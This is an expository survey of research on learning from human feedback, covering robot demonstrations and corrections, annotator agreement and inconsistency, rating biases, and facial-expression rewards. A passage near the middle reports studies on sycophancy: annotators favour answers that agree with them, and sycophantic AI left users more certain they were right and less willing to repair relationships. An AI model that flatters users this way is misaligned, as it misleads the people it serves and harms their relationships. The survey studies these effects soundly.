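Skilled demonstrators rarely make serious mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from one. Engineers noticed this in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. The human drivers stayed near the middle of the road. If the network let the van drift towards the edge, the view no longer matched any of its training examples, and the van could drift further. The mathematical results on how copying errors accumulate concern this situation.

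Less skilled operators may supply some of the missing examples, because they fumble and try again. This may be one reason the inexperienced pair's data helped the policy with memory, though Mandlekar and colleagues did not test this. Bıyık describes an easier way to get such examples. His group's method, ReWiND, plays part of a successful demonstration video backwards, so that a robot reaching for a cup appears to back away from it. A reward model trained on such clips learns to give lower scores as the robot undoes its progress.

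People also can't demonstrate tasks they can't perform. Someone who can quickly show a friend how to lay a tablecloth may be unable to do it by controlling a robot arm. Bıyık's group let people demonstrate with their own hands instead. Their program tracks the hand in a video, finds similar movements in earlier robot recordings and trains on those. These demonstrations took about a fifth as long as teleoperated ones, but the method depends on the robot having made a similar movement before. People can still compare movements they can't perform. The group also used comparisons to fit the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton, whose wearer can judge which of two gaits is more comfortable without being able to demonstrate either.

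With written answers, the mismatch can be reversed, because the annotator may have information that the model lacks. A model trained on those answers may then learn to make claims it has no information to support. Similarly, in an experiment by Jeong and colleagues, training on simulated doctors' edits increased unsupported content.

An accurate, well-written answer can therefore be a good demonstration for one model and a harmful one for another that lacks the facts.

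### Nudges, edits and speech

A correction begins with something the system did, so it covers situations that a skilled demonstrator would never have reached. People make corrections by taking over the controls, pushing a robot arm or editing a draft. But one correction usually changes several things at once. A tenant who deletes an apology from an email to her landlord also makes the email shorter, and the developer can't tell which change she wanted. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may also steer towards a puddle.

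*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) lets the person explain the correction aloud. The robot scores its behaviour with a weighted sum of features, such as distance from cones, distance from puddles and speed. Earlier methods adjust each feature's weight in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature. After the swerve, they adjust the weights as if the driver dislikes cones and likes puddles.

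In QuickLAP, a language model first picks out the features that the person's remark concerns. A second call to a language model proposes a change to each weight and states how confident it is. The system then combines this with the physical correction:

change in weight = (σ²·Δ + μ) / (Λ·σ² + 1)

Here Δ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the change the language model proposes, and σ² is its uncertainty. Λ measures how strongly the system keeps the weight near its old value. It is low for features the remark concerns and high for all others.

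Suppose the swerve takes the car one unit further from the cone and one unit closer to the puddle, and the driver says "stay away from the cones". For distance from cones, the language model proposes a change of 2 with high confidence (μ = 2, σ² = 0.1) and marks the feature as relevant (Λ = 1). The weight on that feature rises by (0.1 + 2) / 1.1, or about 1.9. The remark doesn't concern puddles, so the model marks distance from puddles as irrelevant (Λ = 100), and with σ² = 9 and μ = 0 the weight on it falls by only 0.01. If the driver had said "be careful", the language model might have marked both features as relevant with low confidence. With Λ = 1, σ² = 9 and μ = 0 for both, the cone weight would rise by 0.9 and the puddle weight would fall by 0.9, so the robot would again conclude that she likes puddles.

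Abi Nader and colleagues report that the system cuts the error in the learned weights by over 70%. That figure comes from simulations in which a program made the corrections at preset moments and supplied the remarks, and not every simulation reached it. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the error fell by 87%, from 0.59 with physical corrections alone to 0.08. With a simulated robot arm, it fell by 56%, from 0.10 to 0.04.

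They then tested the system on people. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a real robot arm, and the versions that included speech again did better than physical corrections alone. In the main study, 15 non-experts used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car. Each participant watched the desired driving, corrected the car by hand and voice, and then watched what it had learned. The average error was 0.58 with physical corrections alone and 0.46 with QuickLAP, a statistically significant reduction of 21% (p = 0.040). Participants also ranked QuickLAP higher and found it more understandable and collaborative, but did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

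The study's most useful result came from a version that updated the weights from speech alone, although its language model still received a description of the physical correction. In simulation it did about as well as the full system, but with the non-experts its error was 0.57, hardly better than with no speech. The simulated remarks referred directly to the robot's features, while real people said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of them. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

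The researchers also chose a single behaviour for every participant to try to teach. This let them measure the error, but it means the study tested how well people can convey a given goal, not how well the system learns what they themselves want.

### Learning from a collaborator's own actions

People who are busy with a task give fewer corrections, but how they do their own part also shows what they want. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this behavior as implicit feedback in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their method, PIE, combines it with evaluative feedback from two buttons, one for good actions and one for bad.

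In the test of PIE, a robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than one ingredient on the worktop at a time. PIE treats each of the person's actions as a choice over everything else she could have done at that moment, using the same formula as reward-rational choice. If she returns the mushrooms to the robot while the olives are still on the worktop, that is evidence that she dislikes clutter. Pressing the "good" button counts as preferring the robot's action to its alternatives, and pressing the "bad" button counts as the reverse.

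The method assumes that a person has the same preferences for the robot's actions as for her own, so that someone who keeps her own side tidy wants the robot to do the same. It also assumes that she chooses each action for its immediate benefit. It would therefore infer the wrong preferences from a cook who accepts a cluttered worktop now to save time later.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. Candon and colleagues then recorded 21 people making three pizzas each and ran the learning methods on the recordings. The errors were 0.85 with both, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone. The order was the same as in the simulations, but the overall difference between the three was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

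A second measure was the share of the robot's actions that would have differed from the best ones. This was 36% with both kinds of feedback, 33% with actions alone and 47% with buttons alone, so adding the buttons to the actions brought no visible benefit. Errors were higher with people than in simulation, but the two are not directly comparable because people made three pizzas instead of ten. The simulated person also pressed a button after every robot action and was always right, whereas the real participants pressed when they chose to, and the robot sometimes had to remind them.

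Studies of this size can detect large average differences, particularly when each person tries every method and serves as her own comparison. They can also reveal errors that nobody had thought to simulate, since even one participant who steers the wrong way shows that people do this. But they can't show how common such errors are. A mistake that one user in ten makes would be absent from a random group of 15 people about 21% of the time. The participants are also rarely a random group. For example, 16 of the 21 pizza makers were students.

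### When nobody intervenes

Most of the time, a person supervising a robot does nothing. Developers who ignore this inaction discard most of the data, but treating it as approval means assuming that the person was watching, had time to react and thought objecting was worth the trouble.

Bıyık's group built a method called MILE around the last of these. It assumes that a person compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, and takes over if the gain exceeds the effort. In simplified form,

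P(takeover) = Φ(gain − cost)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gain just covers the cost. With a cost of 1, the person takes over 16% of the time when she has nothing to gain, 50% when she would gain 1 and 98% when she would gain 3. Silence is therefore strong evidence against serious mistakes and weak evidence against small ones. The formula also allows for unnecessary takeovers, because the person acts on her expectation. She may grab the controls from a robot that was about to do the right thing.

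The method applies when the robot knows that the person is present and able to intervene. Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be fine, in which case the person gains 0 by taking over, or bad, in which case she gains 3. If she is watching and does nothing, the chance that the action was fine rises from 50% to 97%. If she is looking at her phone 40% of the time and the robot can't tell when, it rises only to 69%. A robot that ignored this possibility would become steadily more confident in actions that nobody had checked.

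Even attentive people take over some time after a mistake begins. If a robot acts ten times a second and the person needs a second to respond, about ten bad actions pass before the takeover. Some methods therefore also count the period just before a takeover as bad. This catches those actions, but if the period is too long, it also penalises actions that were fine. The right length depends on the person and on how obvious the mistake was, and a recording of the takeover alone shows neither.

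## Studies of people comparing and rating outputs

Annotators who are asked for a judgement have to respond, so researchers don't have to interpret silence. But an annotator with no preference between two emails must still pick one, and the dataset records that pick in the same way as a firm preference. Researchers therefore check whether judgements are reliable and whether they are valid. A judgement is reliable if the same question gets the same answer from another annotator, or from the same one later. It is valid if it reflects the quality the developer wants to measure. If every annotator always picks the longer email, their judgements are perfectly reliable but do not measure usefulness.

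### How often annotators agree

Two annotators who choose between A and B by tossing coins agree half the time. If they can also declare a tie, and use all three options equally often, they agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

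In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, four annotators compared each pair of answers. Their agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 samples. With few ties and chance agreement of 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.34 and 0.6.

Ties can make agreement look worse than it is. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases. But they picked opposite winners in only 10%, and in the other 46% one of them called a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

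When most answers deserve the same label, raters can often agree by chance. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters scored each answer, and all three agreed 81% of the time. If 90% of answers deserve the same label, three raters who pick that label at random 90% of the time, without reading the answers, will all agree 73% of the time.

Agreement also depends on what the annotators have to judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), they decided whether an answer broke a specific written rule, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 judgements (κ = 0.76). Annotators for *AlignDiff* (2023) agreed well on concrete attributes of a simulated walker, such as its speed, and less well on how human it looked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), raters judged how far emotional-support answers soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user. Agreement was 0.08 to 0.27 among ordinary raters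 and 0.40 to 0.80 among experts, measured with different statistics that both equal 1 for perfect agreement. The experts agreed least about endorsement.

Developers can also raise measured agreement by discarding scores that disagree. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. They collected three to five scores per pair, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They then kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. The three scores kept all favour the second answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the first.

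*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the individual judgements in two datasets. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the dataset above. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference.

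### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few repeats, this difference could be due to chance, but because of it the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

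Comparing how often annotators agree with each other and how often they repeat their own choices can show whether they disagree because of noise or because they want different things. If all annotators share the same preferences but each picks the better answer only 80% of the time, two of them agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A single annotator who judges the same pair twice also agrees with herself 68% of the time. If people instead repeat their own choices 90% of the time but match other people's only 68% of the time, some of the disagreement must reflect stable differences between people.

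The 67% agreement between people in *HREF* and the 68% self-agreement above are not directly comparable, because they come from different people judging different answers. A fair test would measure both on the same items and prevent annotators from repeating their earlier judgments from memory. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, and saw repeated pairs after a long delay and in reversed order. They also saw pairs of identical answers, which expose raters who are not paying attention.

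### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not record a preference. They start from the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often almost unrelated. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People who have no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

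People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They respond differently to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. A constructed preference is some evidence of what the person cares about, but a different wording might have produced a different preference.

Annotators can also interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply her own interpretation consistently for months, so asking her the same question twice does not reveal the disagreement.

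Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets with 100-point ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), they scored how harmful prompts were. A program found pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

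The inconsistency rate in PRISM is hard to interpret. In the main results, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main results contained the same answer twice. In the others, the annotator may have liked one answer more.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points.

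| Classification | Cases | Example and the scores one person gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

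These cases show that people sometimes score identical answers very differently. The classification is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the content. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores, but the annotator may have misused the scale or compared the reply with others she had just read. The shares apply only to inconsistent judgements, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations.

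In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested how wording affects scores, using three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

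Comparing the average scores for these pairs distinguishes noise from bias. On two differently worded questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of annotators changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the changes largely cancelled out, with averages of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, 24.2% changed their scores by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that drop, though some people may have seen a real difference between the two requests.

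### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The headline result in *Position* is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Ghafouri and colleagues first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of her ratings

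A value near 1 means her ratings within a theme vary about as much as her ratings of unrelated prompts. A value well below 1 suggests she has a settled view of the theme.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Annotators' inconsistency also correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. If inconsistency were harmless noise, both halves should have had about the same average. Removing one half, however, would move the overall average by only about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

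To measure reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6% figure.

The measure may also count careful judgement as inconsistency. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about weapons at 95 or above, while another spreads them from 20 to 100 because she thinks some are much more dangerous than others. The second has higher variance within the theme. Strict annotators' scores also have little room to vary near 100, which could explain part of the correlation.

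Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different people. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering on this measure improves a reward model.

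The cheapest remedy the researchers propose is to repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. On a $5,000 project with 10,000 annotations, repeating 5% would add $250. This identifies very unreliable annotators, but the researchers also recommend adding reworded items to detect constructed preferences and interviewing annotators to learn how they interpret the criteria.

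### Disagreement as a difference in values

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most disagreement to differences in taste and only a minority to errors. Three of them read 50 contested pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

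This method shows what contested pairs have in common, but not why each annotator chose as she did. Annotators may split over two answers of very different lengths because none of them has a firm preference about length. To show that differences in taste caused the split, the researchers would need evidence that the same people keep choosing short answers.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that several answers can be right at once. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which may be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would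 discard the others.

The 79% is not itself evidence of different values. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. Participants' written explanations are better evidence, since some contain coherent local or practical reasons for answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

*PluriHarms* offers a stronger test. Models that took account of the individual annotator predicted harm ratings significantly better than models that predicted a consensus, which would not happen if disagreement between annotators were pure noise. Some of the improvement could still come from how people use the scale, since a model can do better just by learning that one annotator gives high numbers. A study could rule this out by checking whether the model also predicts how each annotator ranks the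 prompts. The annotators were all in the United States and judged prompts in English, so their values probably varied less than those of users worldwide.

These findings are compatible with those of Ghafouri and colleagues, even though they come partly from the same dataset. An annotator can have a stable view about violence and none about corporate privacy. Repeating items can show which of her judgements are stable, and comparing them with other people's repeated judgements shows how much stable disagreement remains. Researchers can replace "helpful" with specific criteria, such as accuracy and practicality, to test whether that disagreement comes from values or from different readings of the word. If the disagreement disappears, the original question was unclear.

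The cause determines the remedy. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has one true preference. Their method guesses the true preferences from everyone's answers, estimates how often each annotator matches them, and then revises the guesses by giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats this until the estimates settle. Each pair then receives a consistency score,

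s = 1 + P · log₂P + (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P)

where P is the share of the reliability-weighted vote that favours one answer. With five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote scores 1, a 4–1 vote 0.28 and a 3–2 vote 0.03. The method converts the score into a training weight between one half and one, so the model learns less from contested pairs but doesn't ignore them.

This makes sense for careless mistakes, but it can suppress a minority with different needs. In the earlier college admissions chatbot example, the low-income users who wanted to hear about the Pell Grant would regularly disagree with the majority, so the method would probably score them as unreliable, however consistent they were. Zhang and colleagues instead train reward models on everyone's judgements to predict a range of scores for each answer, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. On a measure of how well models tell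 contested pairs from agreed ones, where chance scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, their models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones. The developer must still decide what the system should do when people want different things.

### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

Annotators can agree because they share a bias. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found that annotators as a group preferred long answers, but in their own data individuals often disagreed about the right length. A developer who trains on the average would lengthen answers for everyone, including people who wanted short ones. Researchers also can't tell from such averages whether annotators reward length itself or the extra information in longer answers. To find out, they would need to compare answers that differ only in padding.

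Annotators in Wang and colleagues' data favoured the first and second answers about equally, with an average score of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3. Opposite habits among individual annotators could have cancelled out, but the average rules out a strong shared preference for either position.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how a confident tone affects human ratings. They told language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowdworkers noticed with those that experts found. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors the crowdworkers perceived, so a developer who asks about accuracy separately may not escape the bias. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The models date from 2023, and the size of the effect may differ for today's more fluent answers.

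*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that annotators favour agreement with the user. The study took human comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and used a language model to label how the answers in each pair differed, for example in relevance, authority or agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen, and agreement with the user was among the best predictors. This analysis controls for the other labelled features, but agreeable answers may differ in ways that nobody labelled. The earlier covariance results explain how training can amplify even a mild preference of this kind.

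*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model, then rated its responses. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

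The participants' ratings may have been sincere and consistent, so repeating the question or giving more weight to reliable annotators would not have revealed the problem. Cheng and colleagues detected it by measuring a separate outcome, the participants' willingness to make amends. A developer could ask users some time later whether the advice helped, or ask someone outside the conflict to judge it. An outsider would be less flattered by the advice but would also know less about what happened. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions shortly after the conversation, so their results do not establish how participants later treated the other person.

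### Ratings against rankings

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people may choose A over B when comparing them, yet give B the higher score when rating each separately. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with language-model answers. They collected scores for individual answers, then compared the preferences those scores implied with direct choices between the same pairs of answers. The scores and choices disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators.

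Scores and direct choices will sometimes disagree because a scale with few points produces ties. An annotator who gives both emails a 5 may still pick one when asked. Bansal and colleagues also found a difference that ties don't explain. Annotators gave higher scores to denser answers, but put more weight on accuracy when comparing two answers directly. The form of the question can therefore change which quality gets rewarded. It can also change the result of an evaluation. A model trained on direct choices beat one trained on scores when annotators compared their answers directly, but not when annotators scored them one at a time. Testing a model with the same kind of question that produced its training data can therefore overstate its improvement.

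### Can an annotator's stress bias her judgements?

Annotators' working conditions might also affect their judgements. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many annotators worked under the same strain, their judgements would shift in the same direction.

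In the simplest version of the model, a fraction f of judgements come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The average preference for that answer then rises by f · δ. If 20% of judgements are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model.

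Shared conditions also make the data less informative than its size suggests. The effective number of independent annotators is

N / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where N is the total number of annotators, n is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the data contain only as much independent information as 48 annotators would provide. The correlation does not enlarge the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate.

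All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data from raters, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, not from people comparing chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that raters will favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Testing this would require either a controlled experiment or records that AI companies do not publish.

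Their planned pilot would not test the hypothesis either. It would measure the emotional style of answers to 200 prompts at three stages in the training of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the new comparisons used in that training. The pilot could show whether the proposed measures of style are reliable and whether preference training increases the style. A direct test would have annotators judge the same pairs before and after a shift of distressing work, with a comparison group doing neutral work.

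### Scoring an agent while it acts

People can also score a robot or a game-playing agent as it acts, before they know how the attempt will end. In TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict the signal each action would receive and takes the action with the highest prediction. People need a moment to react, so the method can spread each signal over the last few actions.

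A TAMER agent does not add up predicted future signals, because Knox and Stone assume that a person who approves of an action has already considered where it will lead. Adding them up would also risk the endless loops described earlier, since people tend to praise more than they criticize.

TAMER works best if the same action always receives the same score, but people also react to whether the agent is improving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog and found that their feedback on a behaviour depended on how the dog had been performing. Suppose a user thinks an email is worth 6 out of 10. She praises it if the assistant's recent emails were mostly worth 4, says nothing if they were mostly worth 6, and complains if they were mostly worth 8. An agent that treats these reactions as fixed scores would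 conclude that the same email had become worse as its own work improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed their method, COACH, for this kind of feedback. It treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior. Positive scores make the action more likely, in proportion to their size, and negative scores make it less likely. A score of zero changes nothing, so the agent keeps a good habit after the praise stops.

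COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the person gives no feedback, which helps because people often give less feedback as a training session goes on. If she has stopped responding because the agent now does what she expects, the policy should stay as it is. But she may also be tired or have given up on a mistake that the agent keeps making, and COACH would then leave the mistake in place.

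## Laboratory studies of faces and voices as approval signals

A person who has stopped pressing buttons may still frown when a robot makes a mistake. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that people already scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and scold automatic doors. These reactions are unprompted, so a system that could read them would get training data without extra effort from the user. Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness relied on the same idea.

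### From a recording to a reward

Suppose a webcam films the tenant while she reads a draft email. Software finds her face in each frame and estimates the position of her head and the strength of her facial action units, which are small muscle movements such as lowering the eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth. Some people look stern at rest, so developers often subtract each person's average expression. A decoder uses a few seconds of these movements to estimate the chance that she approves, say 70%. Training then uses this estimate as the reward for the assistant's last action. With a sound recording, the software starts from pitch, loudness and words instead.

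It can be hard to tell which action a reaction refers to. Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some began early because viewers could often see the event coming. An agent that acts once a second would take about six actions in that 6.4-second window.

The decoder also has to learn what the movements mean, so it needs recordings labelled with whether the person approved. Three studies that trained systems on faces took these labels from ratings, keypresses and money.

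### Three attempts to train on faces

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other simple subjects. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches in front of a webcam, and software measured their expressions. Ratings correlated positively with amusement (0.55) and negatively with frowning concentration (−0.58).

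Another 28 people then viewed 334 sketches. Sketch RNN generates each sketch from a list of 128 numbers, so the researchers trained one network to predict viewers' expressions from those numbers. A second network learned to adjust the numbers to increase predicted amusement and contentment and reduce predicted sadness and concentration. In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the new model's sketches 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times. The new sketches also produced more amused and fewer sad expressions in a separate test with 76 people.

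The new cats had larger, smiling faces, which could mean that the model draws better cats or only that it draws cats that make people smile. The preference test suggests that the sketches did improve. But Jaques and colleagues did not train a version of the model on ratings of the same sketches, so their study doesn't show whether viewers' facial expressions are as useful for training as their ratings.

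In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam and analysed data from 498 of them. The visitors trained an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros* using the TAMER method, with one key for approval and another for disapproval. The researchers then trained a decoder to predict which key a person had pressed, using the two seconds of video around the keypress. On people who were not in its training data, the decoder was right 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the experimental group, compared with about 50% for guessing.

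Li and colleagues trained agents with the decoder by replaying the recorded sessions instead of live, replacing each keypress with the decoder's guess. In the group where the decoder was most accurate, the agent reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the true keypresses in the same simplified form. In the other three groups, it did only slightly better than an agent trained on random feedback.

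The choice of clips also made the decoder's task easier. Every clip came from a moment when the visitor had an opinion and was expressing it. An agent that learned from faces alone would also have to recognise when a person's expression isn't a reaction to what the agent is doing.

Cui and colleagues had seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive erratically around a grid, without pressing keys to give feedback. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers received its earnings as poker chips, which they later exchanged for a gift card. The researchers could therefore assume that viewers liked seeing the taxi pick up passengers and disliked seeing it crash.

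The decoder takes the viewer's facial and head movements and estimates which of the three events has just happened. It receives no information about the game, so researchers can try it on other tasks. The researchers combined its estimates over an episode to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, averages 0 for random guesses, and is −1 if every pair is reversed. On episodes held back from training, the decoder did significantly better than chance (p = 0.002).

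The researchers also tried the task themselves by watching the viewers' reactions alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. Their average τ was 0.21, which means ordering about 60% of pairs correctly. The best of the six reached 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and one scored below zero. So the recordings contained usable information, but most of the researchers struggled to extract it.

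During the pandemic, the researchers tested the decoder live on ten friends at home. As it drove, the taxi updated its estimates of which objects were best to reach. It earned more than random driving would have in nine of the ten sessions, but it ranked passengers as best with high confidence in only three.

Cui and colleagues then applied the decoder to recordings of 14 of the original viewers watching a robot arm sort recycling. After averaging over the viewers, it ranked eight arm movements in roughly the right order (τ = 0.70). This is evidence that reactions carry over from one task to another, although a household robot would not have 14 people's reactions to average. The team tried and failed to decode finer information, such as whether each of the taxi's actions was the best available.

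### What participants knew and what they had at stake

| Study | What people knew about the use of their faces | What depended on the agent's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | They could see their own webcam image, but the paper does not report their instructions | The paper reports no payment |
| *Super Mario* | Two groups believed that their faces would help train the agent, and two heard only about the keys | In two groups, a place on a leaderboard |
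| Taxi, recorded sessions | The researchers were recording reactions "for research purposes" | Their pay |

Li and colleagues' four groups show how much these conditions matter. The researchers told some visitors that happy and sad expressions would count as feedback, although only the keys had any effect. This instruction raised the decoder's accuracy from 66% to 70% without a leaderboard and from 73% to 78% with one. Visitors given the instruction also moved their faces more, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. A visitor who deliberately smiles to reward the agent is giving evaluative feedback with her face instead of a key. Her signal is clearer than a spontaneous expression, but it takes effort and she can fake it.

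The leaderboard, which compared each visitor with relatives or friends training agents in the same room, raised accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, more than the instruction did. Competition may have made people care more about the agent, but some may have been reacting to a relative's or friend's score instead.

Pay has a similar effect, since a viewer who loses $5 when the taxi hits a parked car has a reason to wince. Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of payment worsened the results of their live test. Most people have less at stake in the wording of an email, so their reactions will probably be weaker than those of paid viewers.

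### Mistakes that people notice but do not show

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could tell from users' faces when a robot had said something wrong. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with the robot Furhat. Its scripts included interruptions, irrelevant comments, and too much or too little information. After each exchange, the user pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake. Users reported mistakes in 27% of 2,600 exchanges.

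The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen exchange without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best model scored 0.48. The same method could recognise obvious confusion, scoring 0.78 on a small set of online clips that showed it.

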